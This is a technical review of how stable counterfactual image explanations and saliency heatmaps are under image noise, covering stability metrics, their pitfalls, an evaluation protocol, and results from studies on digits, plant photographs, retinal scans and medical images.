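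Pohland and Tomlin summarise this as an improvement from about one-fifth correct to closer to one-third. The noisy images account for roughly two-thirds of the gain on the lunar images and more than four-fifths on the signs. Without them, the average rises from 21.4% to between 27.0% and 28.4% on the lunar images, and only from 20.8% to between 21.0% and 23.0% on the signs. The starting level also means little, because a model that always answered "pixelation" would get 16.7%. LLaMA apparently came close to this, and in the published examples it also describes noisy and overexposed signs as pixelated.

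The gain for noise is large, however, which makes sense because a grainy image and a clean copy differ mainly in the grain. The counterfactual images helped much less with brightness and contrast, and LLaMA sometimes got the direction wrong, for instance by identifying low contrast as the problem when the contrast was too high. It is a small model by 2026 standards, so a newer one might make better use of the same pairs. Pohland and Tomlin didn't test whether people make better use of them, but they recommend such a test.

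After fine-tuning on 3,000 more low-competency images with the correct explanations, LLaMA was right without a counterfactual image 98.2% of the time on the lunar images and 99.8% on the signs. Adding a counterfactual image lowered the lunar result to between 95.7% and 96.7% and made almost no difference for the signs. But all the training images were low-competency, so the model only had to learn to recognise each kind of degradation. It would probably still answer "over-saturated" for an over-saturated image even if saturation didn't affect the classifier.

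## How to measure stability under noise

To test stability, an engineer generates one counterfactual image from a clean photograph and another from a noisy copy, then measures the distance between them. The result depends on the distance metric, which photographs are included in the average, and most of all whether the test compares the finished images or the edits that produced them.

### Local instability and the local Lipschitz estimate

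Most studies of input changes use local instability, which Artelt, Vaquet and colleagues (2021) defined in *Evaluating Robustness of Counterfactual Explanations*. Let x be the original image and x_cf its counterfactual. Let x̃ be a noisy copy drawn at random from a distribution p(x), and x̃_cf the counterfactual of that copy. Local instability is

E_{x̃ ~ p(x)} [ d(x_cf, x̃_cf) ]

which is the distance d between the two counterfactuals, averaged over many noisy copies. A lower value means a more stable explanation.

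The definition leaves p and d open. Artelt and colleagues study Gaussian noise, uniform noise within fixed limits, and masking, which sets randomly chosen features to zero. All three are artificial, although Gaussian noise is a reasonable model of a sensor's read noise. The definition also includes noisy copies whose predicted class has changed. For these copies, the target becomes the original class. So if grain changes the prediction from "30" to "80", local instability compares a picture of an 80 with a picture of a 30 and counts the whole difference between the digits as instability.

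Sahatova and colleagues applied this measure to counterfactual images and added a second one, the local Lipschitz estimate:

L̂(x) = max over sampled x̃ of ‖x_cf − x̃_cf‖₂ / ‖x − x̃‖₂

Here the samples come from a small ball around x. Unlike local instability, the estimate divides the distance the counterfactual moves by the size of the noise, and it keeps only the largest ratio. Suppose the counterfactual moves exactly as far as the photograph did for 49 of 50 noisy copies, and 40 times as far for the last one. The average ratio is 1.78, but the estimate is 40. For realistic noise the average seems more relevant, for the same reason that corruption robustness is an average, but the maximum will show rare jumps that the average hides.

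The estimate is a lower bound that tends to rise with the number of samples, because random samples rarely include the worst direction in a space of 150,528 dimensions. Sahatova and colleagues drew 30 samples for REVISE, whose search is slow, and 50 each for CounteRGAN and C3LT. The smaller number slightly favors REVISE. If a generator is random, the estimate also includes differences between runs that the noise didn't cause. For example, if two runs on the same photograph differ by 2, noise of length 1 gives a ratio of about 2 and noise of length 0.1 a ratio of about 20, even if the noise has no effect.

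For closest counterfactuals there is a limit on how bad things can get. Artelt and colleagues show that if the noise has length at most ε, the two counterfactuals are at most

2ε + 2‖x − x_cf‖

apart, whatever the classifier. The noisy image can always reach the old counterfactual by travelling ε plus the old distance, so its own closest counterfactual is no further away than that, and two points within that distance of the noisy image are at most twice as far from each other. Artelt and colleagues call the bound loose, which is true of a single flat boundary. But in the earlier one-pixel example, with boundaries at −1 and 1 and images at 0.01 and −0.01, the bound is 2.02 and the actual distance is 2.

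### Comparing images and comparing edits

The simplest classifier shows what local instability mostly measures. Suppose the boundary is flat, with w · x + b = 0 and ‖w‖ = 1. The closest counterfactual is the point where a perpendicular from x meets the boundary:

x_cf = x − (w · x + b) w

Now add noise δ to the photograph. The counterfactual of the noisy copy is

x̃_cf = x + δ − (w · x + w · δ + b) w

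The two images differ by δ − (w · δ) w, which is the noise without its component along w. The edits are −(w · x + b) w and −(w · x + w · δ + b) w, which differ by only −(w · δ) w.

If the noise is independent in each of d dimensions, with standard deviation s, then ‖δ‖² averages d s² and (w · δ)² averages s². Therefore

- the images differ by an expected squared distance of (d − 1) s²
- the edits differ by an expected squared distance of s²

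Artelt and colleagues prove the first result for s = 1, where it equals d − 1, and describe it as a curse of dimensionality. For uniform noise between −ε and ε, which has variance ε²/3, the result is (d − 1) ε²/3.

For a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, with values from 0 to 1 and s = 0.05, the counterfactual images differ by √(150,527 × 0.0025), or about 19.4 (root mean square), while the edits differ by only 0.05. Almost all of the distance between the images is therefore noise, since the edit has kept its direction and almost all of its length. The Lipschitz estimate for the same method is just under 1, because the counterfactual moves almost as far as the photograph did.

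A generator that removes all grain and draws the same 8 on both photographs gets the opposite result:

| Method | Distance between images | Distance between edits |
|---|---|---|
| Closest counterfactual, flat boundary | 19.4 | 0.05 |
| Generator that removes all grain | 0 | 19.4 |

Comparing images therefore shows only whether the reader would see the same picture. The engineer is more likely to want to know whether the method made the same change, and comparing edits comes closer to showing that, though it can also mislead. In the second row, the generator made the same change to the digit both times but also removed grain from one photograph. For a search over latent codes, it is fairer to compare only the part of the edit that the search produced, G(z) − G(z₀). For a diffusion method, the engineer could run the model once without guidance, using the same random numbers, and subtract that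 result instead of G(z₀).

The figure of 0.05 also depends on the noise being independent from pixel to pixel. If the noise has covariance matrix Σ, the expected squared distance is wᵀΣw between the edits and trace(Σ) − wᵀΣw between the counterfactual images. If a change in exposure raises every pixel value by 0.05, the change has the same length as the grain, 19.4, but its component along w could be anything from 0 to 19.4, depending on how much the classifier's weights cancel. Results for independent grain therefore don't carry over to exposure, blur or compression, even for a linear classifier.

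### Closest and plausible counterfactuals

Artelt and colleagues suspected that counterfactuals would be more stable if they also had to be plausible. They therefore compared the closest counterfactual with the closest one whose estimated density in the target class exceeds a threshold. They estimated the density by fitting a mixture of Gaussian distributions to the data.

The experiments used three simple classifiers: softmax regression, a decision tree, and GLVQ, which assigns each input to the class of the nearest learned prototype. The data were measurements of wines and of breast tumours, and small images of handwritten digits. The experiments included only test cases that the classifier got right. When there were more than two classes, the target class for the counterfactual was chosen at random. The table gives the median L1 distance (the sum of absolute differences) between the counterfactual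 of the original input and that of a copy with added Gaussian noise of standard deviation 1.

| Data | Classifier | Closest | Plausible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wine | Softmax | 10.16 | 1.87 |
| Wine | Decision tree | 9.25 | 2.42 |
| Wine | GLVQ | 9.95 | 1.74 |
| Breast cancer | Softmax | 24.04 | 22.48 |
| Breast cancer | Decision tree | 24.05 | 23.11 |
| Breast cancer | GLVQ | 23.34 | 21.42 |
| Digits | Softmax | 53.71 | 48.78 |
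| Digits | Decision tree | 56.56 | 49.40 |
| Digits | GLVQ | 57.66 | 49.46 |

The plausible counterfactuals were more stable in all nine comparisons, by 74% to 83% on the wine data but only 4% to 14% on the other two datasets. They were also more stable under masking, even with half of the features masked. In a separate test on two artificial clusters of points, instability grew with the number of dimensions for the decision tree and GLVQ, as the theorem predicts for linear classifiers.

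The linear derivation suggests that the distances between closest counterfactuals mostly measure the noise that the test itself added. Noise with standard deviation 1 changes each feature by 0.80 on average. The wine data have 13 features, the tumour data 30 and the digits 64, so the noise alone has an average L1 length of about 10.4, 23.9 and 51.1 respectively. The measured distances are all close to these values.

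On the wine data, the density requirement apparently pulls both counterfactuals into the same dense region and removes most of the noise. This makes the counterfactuals much more alike, but it doesn't mean the edits are similar. If two inputs are 10.4 apart and their counterfactuals are only 1.9 apart, the edits must differ by at least 8.5. It is still unclear whether plausible counterfactuals give a more stable account of what has to change, and these experiments are very different from tests on photographs with realistic noise and deep networks.

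### How denoising distorts proximity

Removing noise also increases the measured distance between an image and its counterfactual. Suppose the edit that closes the 3 changes 5% of the pixel values by 0.3 each. The mean squared change over all pixel values is then 0.05 × 0.3² = 0.0045. If the generator also removes noise with standard deviation s = 0.05, that adds 0.0025. The total is 0.0070, of which about 36% comes from denoising.

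With absolute instead of squared changes, the share rises to about 72%, because squaring gives more weight to the few large changes.

This makes comparisons between methods unreliable on noisy images. *FiRe* (Zeng, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that copies the original pixels back outside a mask, so it can remove grain only inside the mask. If the mask covers 10% of the image, denoising adds 0.00025 instead of 0.0025, which is 5% of the measured change. The method would have better proximity than an unmasked generator that drew an identical 8. Most of this advantage would disappear on clean images.

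When the noise is simulated, the engineer also has the clean original and can measure the counterfactual's proximity to both the noisy and the clean image. In the example, the counterfactual from the unmasked generator is 0.0070 from the noisy photograph and 0.0045 from the clean one. For a generator that keeps all the grain, these two distances are swapped.

### Images that drop out of the average

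Stability tests often leave out images whose predicted class changes under noise, which is reasonable but affects the result. Suppose an engineer adds noise to 1,000 photographs. The classifier keeps its prediction for 800 of them, and 720 of those 800 get the same edit as before. Stability is 90% if the denominator is 800 and 72% if it is 1,000.

Which classifier appears more stable can depend on whether we calculate stability over all photographs or only those whose prediction stays the same under noise. Suppose we add noise to 1,000 photographs. One classifier keeps its prediction for 800, of which 720 get the same edit, so its stability is 90% over the photographs with unchanged predictions and 72% over all photographs. A second classifier keeps its prediction for 950, of which 808 get the same edit, so its stability is 85% by the first measure and 81% by the second. The first measure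 includes 150 more photographs for the second classifier, and those were probably difficult ones.

The images that drop out are mostly those near the boundary, and more of them drop out as the noise gets stronger. With a flat boundary and independent grain, a photograph at distance m from the boundary crosses it with probability Φ(−m/s), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. For s = 0.05, that is 16% at a distance of 0.05 and 2% at a distance of 0.10. For photographs near the boundary, the more useful finding may be that the decision itself is unreliable. Kuriabov, Miller and Li (2026), in *Optimized Instance Alteration for Explaining and Assessing Robustness of Classifiers*, point out that if a change smaller than the precision of a measurement alters the class, the decision is unstable to measurement noise. Their measure uses small, coherent edits to estimate how easily a classifier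 confuses each class with every other, so it assesses the classifier rather than the stability of its explanations.

A second selection happens when a study scores only the valid counterfactual images. *On Quantitative Evaluations of Counterfactuals* (Hvilshøj, Iosifidis and Assent, 2021) does this for every score except validity. This favours methods that fail on difficult images, because the failures don't count against their other scores. If noise lowers validity, the remaining images may score better on average even though the method has become worse.

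### What image metrics miss under noise

L1 and L2 distances count removed grain as change and also give good scores to adversarial perturbations. Hvilshøj and colleagues compared three methods on handwritten digits without added noise. The table gives the size of the change (L1 plus L2), a version of FID that uses a small digit network, and the share of valid counterfactual images that a second classifier assigned to the same class.

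| Method | Size of change | FID | Second classifier agrees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient search over pixels | 16.07 | 50.23 | 73.38% |
| Search guided by an autoencoder | 42.76 | 308.43 | 37.71% |
| Invertible generative network | 99.17 | 90.73 | 93.13% |

Only the third method made digits that looked convincing to a human observer, yet the first made the smallest changes and had the best FID. *Looking in the mirror* reports the same problem in training. Its generator began to produce adversarial perturbations when it was trained with a plain penalty on distance.

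**SSIM**, the structural similarity index, compares small windows of two images by brightness, contrast and pattern. Sahatova and colleagues used it alongside L1 because pixel distances ignore shapes. The part of the formula that deals with contrast and pattern is

(2σ_xy + c) / (σ_x² + σ_y² + c)

where σ_x² and σ_y² are the variances in the two windows, σ_xy is their covariance, and c is usually 0.0009 for pixel values from 0 to 1. In a window of plain sky, the sharp photograph has almost no variance and the grainy one has 0.0025, so the value falls to 0.26. In a window on the edge of the digit, with a variance of 0.04, the same grain leaves it at 0.97. When grain survives in one counterfactual image and not in the other, SSIM will show the largest difference in the sky, where neither edit changed anything.

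**LPIPS** measures how differently a trained network responds to two images. It is less sensitive than L1 to small shifts in position, but its sensitivity to grain or blur depends on the network's training. The engineer can check this by measuring the LPIPS distance between the sharp and noisy originals before making any counterfactual images. If that distance is 0.20 and the distance between the counterfactual images is 0.21, the second number may reflect little more than the noise itself.

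A method that changes nothing scores zero on each of these distances between a counterfactual image and its original, so zero is not the best value.

**FID** compares two sets of images, so it can't measure stability. Shuffling the counterfactuals of a hundred photographs would leave it unchanged. Hvilshøj and colleagues note that a good generator could get a low FID while ignoring its inputs. The most realistic method did get the best FID in their test on faces, though, so the metric's failure on digits isn't general. When FID is used to measure realism under noise, the result depends on the reference set, because clean reference images favour generators that remove grain and noisy ones favour generators that keep it. Counterfactual images also share most of their pixels with the originals, which makes the two sets look more alike than they should. *From Visual Explanations to Counterfactual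 Explanations with Latent Diffusion* (2025) describes a variant, split FID, that divides both sets in half and compares counterfactuals only with originals they weren't made from.

**IM1** divides the error of an autoencoder trained on the target class by the error of one trained on the original class, so a low value suggests that the image resembles the target class. Grain that neither autoencoder can reproduce raises both errors and pushes the ratio towards 1. For example, if errors of 2 and 6 each rise by 10, the ratio goes from 0.33 to 0.75, even though the picture shows the same digit. Hvilshøj and colleagues found that even without noise, IM1 hardly distinguished the three methods on photographs of faces (0.98, 0.99 and 1.03).

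**Second classifiers** are better at exposing adversarial perturbations, as the digit results show, but they may also misclassify noisy images. Suppose a second classifier agrees with 90% of the counterfactual images from sharp photographs and 60% of those from grainy ones. If its accuracy on unedited photographs falls from 95% to 63% under the same grain, we can infer almost nothing about the counterfactual images from the drop in agreement. Agreement also depends on which second classifier is used. When Hvilshøj and colleagues rescaled the pixel values and trained new models to match, agreement on the same images from the pixel search fell from 73% to 48%.

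Researchers also dispute whether the two classifiers should agree. Ntrougkas, Mezaris and Patras (2026), in *Counter-DECEIVR*, make counterfactual images for deepfake detectors and argue that agreement is neither expected nor desired, because detectors rely on different evidence. Bender and colleagues use agreement as a stand-in for conditions they can't check directly, including that realistic images very close to the counterfactual should also get the target class. An engineer can test that condition more directly by adding faint grain to the finished counterfactual image and checking its class, but this measures how secure the image's validity is, not whether the explanation is stable.

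COUT, a score used by Ntrougkas and colleagues, handles the removal of grain better than most scores do. It ranks pixels by how much the edit changed them and inserts them into the original image in ten steps, largest changes first. At each step, the classifier scores the image for the target class and the original class. COUT is the average target score minus the average original-class score. In the example with an edit of 0.3 and grain of 0.05, nearly all the pixels of the new digit go in at the first step. A jump in the target score at that step means the classifier responded to the digit, while a slow climb over all ten steps means it probably responded to the removal of grain. Ntrougkas and colleagues didn't use COUT for this purpose, and their test images had no added noise.

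### Overlap of concepts

Comparing changes that can be named avoids most of the problems with comparing pixels. Suppose the edit to the sharp photograph changes the digit and the rim, and the edit to the grainy one changes the digit and the sky. The overlap is the number of shared changes divided by the number of distinct changes across both edits, which here is one third. *Regional Explanations via Causal Sufficiency and Necessity* (2026) uses this kind of overlap to compare explanations before and after adding Gaussian noise to the training inputs, although its explanations are regions of data, not counterfactual images.

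Counting the attributes that an edit changes isn't enough to measure stability, because edits that change different attributes can get the same count. *Diffusion Counterfactuals for Image Regressors* (2025) uses a separate network to predict 40 attributes of each face and reports the average number that an edit changes. An edit that changes only the hair and one that changes only the smile both score 1.

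Hvilshøj and colleagues propose a finer version, the label variation score. For each label, a separate classifier computes probabilities for the original and counterfactual images, and the score is the average divergence between the two. They tested it on images of digits whose labels depended only on a few coloured pixels in the corner. Using the score, they found that two of the three methods had also altered the irrelevant digits.

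These measures can be wrong when the networks that label the attributes make mistakes, for example on a blurred sign. They also can't detect changes in attributes that aren't on the list. Most lists include hair colour and glasses but not grain, so a generator that removed grain from every image would appear to have changed nothing else. Adding "grainy" and "blurred" to the list would fix this, and classifiers for these attributes are easy to train when the noise is simulated.

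### Moran's index

Kareem, Bosman and colleagues (2026), in *Does Target Class Matter?*, propose a simpler check for strange patterns. Moran's index, a statistic from geography, measures whether neighbouring places have similar values:

I = (n/W) · Σᵢ Σⱼ wᵢⱼ (xᵢ − x̄)(xⱼ − x̄) / Σᵢ (xᵢ − x̄)²

Here n is the number of pixels, x̄ is their mean, wᵢⱼ is 1 if pixels i and j touch (including at corners) and 0 otherwise, and W is the sum of these weights. Smooth shapes score close to 1 and random dots about 0. A fine checkerboard also scores about 0, because each pixel differs from its neighbours at the sides but matches those at the corners. In one example, a handwritten 7 scored 0.723. Three methods that turned it into a 3 produced images that scored between 0.685 and 0.728, while a fourth produced an image with a checkerboard in one corner, which scored 0.451.

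Kareem and colleagues ran five methods on handwritten digits and on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny photographs in ten classes. They used nine classifiers in all and 100 images for each target class. Three of the methods (Min-Edit, C-Min-Edit and PIECE) search the latent codes of a GAN. Alibi-CF is close to Wachter and colleagues' search over pixels, and alibi-Proto-CF adds an autoencoder and a typical example of the target class. The table gives the share of attempts that reached the target class in time and the average index of the successful attempts.

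| Method | Success, digits | Index, digits | Success, photographs | Index, photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C-Min-Edit | 69% | 0.69 | 99% | 0.86 |
| Min-Edit | 62% | 0.70 | 98% | 0.86 |
| PIECE | 27% | 0.70 | 75% | 0.87 |
| Alibi-CF | 61% | 0.68 | 92% | 0.82 |
| Alibi-Proto-CF | 67% | 0.50 | 66% | 0.50 |

The index clearly separates alibi-Proto-CF from the other four methods but barely separates those four from each other. PIECE also shows the selection effect, since its score on digits comes from about a quarter of its attempts. Its success depended heavily on the target class. It turned a 4 into a 9 in 57% of attempts but a 7 into a 6 in only 9%.

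Different measures of plausibility hardly agreed. The rank correlation between IM1 and the average structural similarity to images of the target class was 0.01 on the digits and −0.07 on the photographs. Moran's index correlated slightly more strongly with the same similarity score, at 0.26 and 0.17. Kareem and colleagues conclude that one measure isn't enough and that human validation may be essential.

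They added no noise to the images, and realistic noise would change the index even in an unedited image. Independent grain with standard deviation s leaves the numerator roughly unchanged and increases the denominator, so for an image with variance v, the index drops from I to about I · v/(v + s²). With v = 0.04, grain of s = 0.05 lowers an index of 0.90 to 0.85, and grain of s = 0.2 halves it to 0.45, as low as the index of the digit with the checkerboard. Blur makes neighbouring pixels more alike and raises the index, so a blurred sign would count as more plausible than a sharp one.

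The index might be more useful if the engineer applied it to the edit. An edit that closes the gaps in a 3 is a compact patch with a high index, while one that only removes independent grain has an index near 0. This would be a quick way to spot edits that are mostly denoising, but nobody seems to have tried it, and it wouldn't work for blur or JPEG's blocky errors.

### A protocol for noisy images

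A test that avoids these problems needs more measurements than most studies report, but none of them is difficult.

1. **Use realistic noise at several severities.** The noise should include blur and compression as well as grain, and some real pairs of photographs if possible. Real pairs need careful alignment, because a shift of one pixel would show up in every pixel-based distance. Sahatova and colleagues used Gaussian noise of magnitude 0.001 to 0.01, which they chose so that the digits still looked the same. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, the strongest of these is under 3 steps on a scale of 255. Results should appear separately for each severity, since a single average like the mean corruption error would hide the point at which explanations start to change. The pixel scale also has to be stated, because the squared distance of 376 behind the earlier figure of 19.4 becomes 24 million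 on a scale of 0 to 255.

2. **Report the classifier's accuracy beside validity.** Suppose noise makes the classifier output "80" for 100 of 1,000 photographs of 30 signs. A method that returned every photograph unchanged would then have a validity of 10%. The validity of the unedited noisy images is therefore the baseline. For stability, the report should give three shares of all the images: those that kept their class and their edit, those that kept only their class, and those that changed class. In the earlier example these are 72%, 8% and 20%. The target class should be the same for both photographs wherever the prediction is.

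3. **Run the generator several times on the clean image.** These runs show how much sampling noise alone changes the explanation. Let D_cc be the average squared distance between two runs on the clean photograph, D_nn the same for the noisy one, and D_cn the average between a clean run and a noisy run. The squared distance between the average explanations is D_cn − (D_cc + D_nn)/2. If the three values are 4, 6 and 9, the noise has moved the average explanation by a squared distance of 4, and more than half of the raw figure of 9 is randomness. The rise from 4 to 6 is also a result, since it means that the noise has made the explanations more variable.

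4. **Compare edits as well as images.** The comparison of edits should leave out whatever the generator does without a target class, such as removing grain. Overlap of concepts is probably the best single summary where suitable labels exist. Proximity should be measured to the noisy original and, if there is one, to the clean original.

5. **Ask people what changed.** Raters who see two images side by side and judge whether they look alike will partly be judging the grain. It is better to show each rater one original with its counterfactual image, ask them to name the change, and then check whether the answers for the sharp and noisy photographs agree. Some of the pairs should come from two runs on the same clean photograph, because people will describe even those differently some of the time.

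## What experiments have found

The most direct test of counterfactual images under noise used handwritten digits and noise too faint to see. Other studies made counterfactual images from field photographs or retinal scans, where poor image quality is one of several difficulties. Tests with visible blur, compression or speckle mostly concern saliency maps (heatmaps). These highlight regions of an image without altering it, so the results are only indirect evidence about counterfactual images.

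### Faint noise on handwritten digits

Sahatova and colleagues used REVISE, CounteRGAN and C3LT to turn other digits into 8s. In one experiment, the classifier distinguished only 1s from 8s, with 99.95% accuracy, and every original was a 1. In the other, the classifier distinguished several digits, with 98.16% accuracy, and the originals were 0s, 3s, 4s, 5s and 9s, the digits whose features were most similar to those of an 8. They then added Gaussian noise to the originals at five strengths, from 0.001 to 0.01.

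The table shows validity. The figures without noise come from a separate test in the same paper.

| Method | Originals | Without noise | With noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| REVISE | Several digits | 100% | Stable |
| REVISE | Only 1s | 100% | Stable |
| CounteRGAN | Several digits | 47% | 43%, falling to 36% |
| CounteRGAN | Only 1s | 15% | 15%, falling to 9% |
| C3LT | Several digits | 100% | 100% |
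| C3LT | Only 1s | 65% | 67% at most |

CounteRGAN failed more often with noise, but most of its failures had another cause. With several digits, it failed on 53% of the originals without noise, and the strongest noise added 11 points. With only 1s, it failed on 85%, and noise added 6 points. C3LT's apparent two-point gain is probably due to chance, and the paper's conclusion mentions some decline for C3LT too. REVISE succeeded on all 100 originals, which is still compatible with a true failure rate of about 3%.

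Sahatova and colleagues were surprised that the two-class task was the more fragile one. The choice of digits may explain this. A 1 isn't among the five digits closest to an 8, and turning a single stroke into two loops takes a larger edit than closing the gaps in a 3. The two experiments therefore differ in how hard the edit is as well as in the number of classes.

Validity and stability gave opposite rankings. REVISE always reached the target class, but for several digits its counterfactual images for the original and the noisy copy were further apart than CounteRGAN's. It also had the highest local Lipschitz estimates. CounteRGAN's images drifted further apart as the noise grew, while REVISE's average distance stayed about the same even when the noise was ten times as strong, which suggests that the strength of the noise doesn't determine that distance. Perhaps any small change to the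 input is enough to send the search to a different valid 8. REVISE may also produce some of this variation without noise, which a second run on the same clean digit would show.

The paper's retraining test gives another reason not to rely on validity alone. Sahatova and colleagues trained ten more classifiers from different random starts and checked whether they agreed about the target class. REVISE had reached the target class from every noisy digit, but 19.5% of its images lost their validity in the task with only 1s, as did 4.6% in the other task. C3LT lost almost none. CounteRGAN's validity fell by 1.5 and 9.3 percentage points in the two tasks, where only 10% and 20% of its images had been valid to begin with.

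The paper doesn't report the classifiers' accuracy on noisy digits. Noise this faint probably had little effect on accuracy, so CounteRGAN's explanations may have degraded before accuracy did, but this is an inference. The evaluation used only metrics, with no human judgments of whether the altered digits looked different.

These results may not hold for photographs. The grain in the dusk photograph was 10% of the signal, or about 0.05 on a pixel of middle brightness, which is five times the strongest noise tested. Digits on a plain background are also easy for a generator to reproduce, while a photograph has foliage, lettering and shadows that the generator may get wrong even without noise. Gaussian noise also changes each pixel independently, unlike blur or compression. Still, the experiment shows that some generators are sensitive to noise even under very easy conditions.

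### Field photographs and retinal scans

In *Counterfactual Explanations for Plant Disease Classification* (August 2026), Di Marino, Bevilacqua and colleagues applied DiME to photographs of diseased leaves from two collections: PlantVillage, taken under controlled conditions, and PlantWild, taken in the wild. They replaced DiME's diffusion model with Stable Diffusion, an image generator that works on latent codes, which they fine-tuned on plant images.

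A counterfactual image of a diseased tomato leaf should change the disease but not the species. Di Marino and colleagues therefore measured how well the edits preserved the species, using a score they call Plant Verification Accuracy. On the controlled photographs, DiME lowered this score by 7.1 percentage points, compared with 60 to 65 points for two methods that use variational autoencoders, while changing at least as many of the classifier's decisions. On the wild photographs, DiME lowered the score by 16.6 to 18.6 points, more than twice as much, and the images looked worse.

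This is evidence that a method that works on controlled photographs can do much worse on photographs taken in the field. It is unclear how much of the difference comes from noise, because field photographs vary in lighting and focus but also have cluttered backgrounds, overlapping leaves and unfamiliar angles, which are not noise. One could separate the causes by blurring or compressing the controlled photographs and measuring how much of the extra loss appears. Pohland and Tomlin knew exactly how they had degraded each image, but they made counterfactual images only for the degraded ones, so their experiment lacks a comparison with clean images.

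Image quality also matters in a student project at Imperial College London, although the project added no noise to the images. In *Counterfactuals*, Nguyen (2024) asked for which kinds of image a generator can produce good explanations. The generator was a CycleGAN, a pair of GANs that learn to translate images from one class to the other and back, with an extra training term that rewards changing the classifier's decision. Nguyen distinguished three kinds of difference between classes. Pneumonia causes a difference in texture by clouding a large part of a chest X-ray. Diabetic retinopathy causes a spatial difference by adding small lesions to the retina. Drusen, which are deposits under the retina, cause a structural difference by pushing an existing membrane into bumps.

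| Images | Classifier | Healthy to diseased | Diseased to healthy | Visible edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetic retinopathy | VGG-19 | 100% | 99.4% | Mostly blur |
| Macular oedema (swelling) | AlexNet | 0.8% | 0% | A tear in the retina |
| Drusen | ResNet-50 | 0% | 0.4% | Almost nothing |
| Drawn line with or without a bump | VGG-19 | 97% | 100% | Bump added or flattened |
| Drawn box with or without a white centre | VGG-19 | 100% | 100% | White centre added or removed |

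The percentages are the validity of the counterfactual images, and the last column follows Nguyen's description. In the first row, the generator learned to blur the retina, and the classifier assigned the intended class to nearly all the results. Nguyen suggests that blur hides the lesions of diseased eyes and creates abnormal features in healthy ones. If so, the edit shows something true about the classifier, since it might also classify an out-of-focus photograph of a diseased eye as healthy. But blurring artefacts also led it to classify healthy eyes as diseased, so a doctor who saw only the blur couldn't predict which way the classification would change.

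The same experiment was also an unintended test of how the classifier handles small changes to an image. Nguyen translated each image to the other class and back, which should return something close to the original. For diseased eyes, the average error after the round trip was 0.028. If the pixel values ran from −1 to 1, as they did in training, that is less than 4 steps on a scale of 255. The classifier recognised 56.6% of the original diseased eyes and 89.3% of the reconstructed ones, so the round trip changed its answer for at least 32% of them. The classifier's low accuracy may be part of the reason.

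The second row shows the opposite failure. The edit was visible and made medical sense, but it changed the classifier's answer for only about 2 of 242 healthy scans. Anyone judging these images by eye would have rated the tear above the blur.

In another test, Nguyen pasted white squares onto photographs of healthy retinas and trained classifiers to detect them. The generator drew a square for VGG-19. For AlexNet it only exaggerated areas that were already white, but this still changed the decision in 96% of cases. AlexNet apparently relied more on brightness than on squares. An overexposed photograph might change its decision too, although Nguyen didn't test this.

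Overall, the generator had most success with changes it could apply in the same way to every image. Grain, blur and a colour tint are changes of this kind. If the photographs of one class were blurrier than those of the other, such a generator would probably learn to add blur long before it learned to draw a small lesion. This prediction goes beyond the data, which cover one type of generator, often with only one or two hundred test images per class. Only Nguyen and the classifiers assessed the generated images.

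### Heatmaps that change while accuracy holds

Most of the heatmap results below concern Grad-CAM, which weights each feature map in a network's last convolutional layer by how strongly it affects the class score, then adds the maps up. This gives a coarse map of the regions that support the class. Unlike a generator, Grad-CAM uses no random numbers, so two runs on the same image give the same map.

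The widest test with realistic noise comes from medicine. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Explainable AI in Medical Image Recognition*, Repetto, Maljkovic and colleagues (2026) studied ten heatmap methods on skin photographs, retinal scans and chest X-rays. They trained eight networks on each collection, then reduced the contrast of the test images, compressed them as JPEGs or added speckle. They used three metrics, and no human judges, to compare the heatmaps from before and after these changes.

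The table gives accuracy and, after the slash, the average SSIM between the Grad-CAM maps of clean and corrupted images, where 1 means identical maps.

| Images and network | Clean accuracy | Less contrast | JPEG | Speckle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skin, ResNet-50 | 91% | 90% / 0.92 | 77% / 0.71 | 73% / 0.68 |
| Skin, DenseNet-121 | 92% | 91% / 0.92 | 74% / 0.64 | 75% / 0.64 |
| Skin, VGG-16 | 91% | 91% / 0.86 | 73% / 0.60 | 72% / 0.55 |
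| Skin, ConvNeXt | 93% | 93% / 0.60 | 83% / 0.45 | 75% / 0.38 |
| Chest, ResNet-50 | 94% | 94% / 0.87 | 87% / 0.59 | 64% / 0.55 |
| Chest, DenseNet-121 | 95% | 96% / 0.87 | 89% / 0.54 | 73% / 0.51 |
| Chest, VGG-16 | 95% | 93% / 0.89 | 96% / 0.64 | 66% / 0.51 |
| Chest, ConvNeXt | 94% | 89% / 0.73 | 81% / 0.43 | 72% / 0.47 |

In several cases, the heatmaps changed a lot while accuracy stayed almost the same. ConvNeXt classified 93% of the skin photographs correctly at both full and reduced contrast, but its heatmaps for the two versions had a similarity of only 0.60. VGG-16 was slightly more accurate on compressed chest X-rays than on clean ones, and its heatmaps for the two had a similarity of 0.64.

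Changes in individual predictions can't explain these two cases, even though stable accuracy can hide such changes when some images become right and others become wrong. ConvNeXt got 7% of the clean skin photographs wrong. Even if reduced contrast corrected all of them, only another 7% could have become wrong with accuracy still at 93%, so at least 86% kept their class. If the heatmaps for the other 14% had a similarity of 0, the average similarity for the photographs that kept their class would still be at most about 0.70. The same calculation gives about 0.70 for VGG-16 on the compressed X-rays. Heatmaps can therefore change substantially under realistic noise even when the decision stays the same.

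The chest X-ray results also suggest that heatmaps change early and then level off. Compression lowered ResNet-50's accuracy by seven points and brought the similarity of its maps down to 0.59. Speckle lowered accuracy by thirty points, but similarity was only slightly lower, at 0.55. For ConvNeXt, speckle reduced accuracy more than compression did but changed the maps slightly less. Because these are different corruptions, each tested at a single level, the results can't show the order in which maps and accuracy change as one kind of noise grows.

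Explanations didn't always degrade before accuracy did. On the retinal scans, speckle lowered ResNet-50's accuracy from 95% to 89%, but the maps from Grad-CAM++, a refinement of Grad-CAM, kept a similarity of 0.92. This stability isn't necessarily good, because if the map stays the same when the classifier's answer becomes wrong, a reader can't tell from the map that anything has changed.

Accuracy loss was also a poor predictor of which corruption would change the explanations most. On retinal scans, reduced contrast lowered the accuracy of ViT, a transformer network, less than compression or speckle did, but it changed the explanation maps more. ViT classified 93% of the clean scans correctly, compared with 91% under reduced contrast, 90% under compression and 88% under speckle. The similarity scores for its maps from LibraGrad, a method for transformers, were 0.54, 0.61 and 0.75 respectively.

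The choice of heatmap method mattered as much as the noise. With reduced contrast, ResNet-50's Grad-CAM maps of skin had a similarity of 0.92, while its plain pixel gradient maps had a similarity of only 0.36. The gradient maps changed much more in fine detail than in the rough location they highlighted. They scored 0.82 on Repetto and colleagues' agreement score, which smooths each map over small windows and compares the two as distributions.

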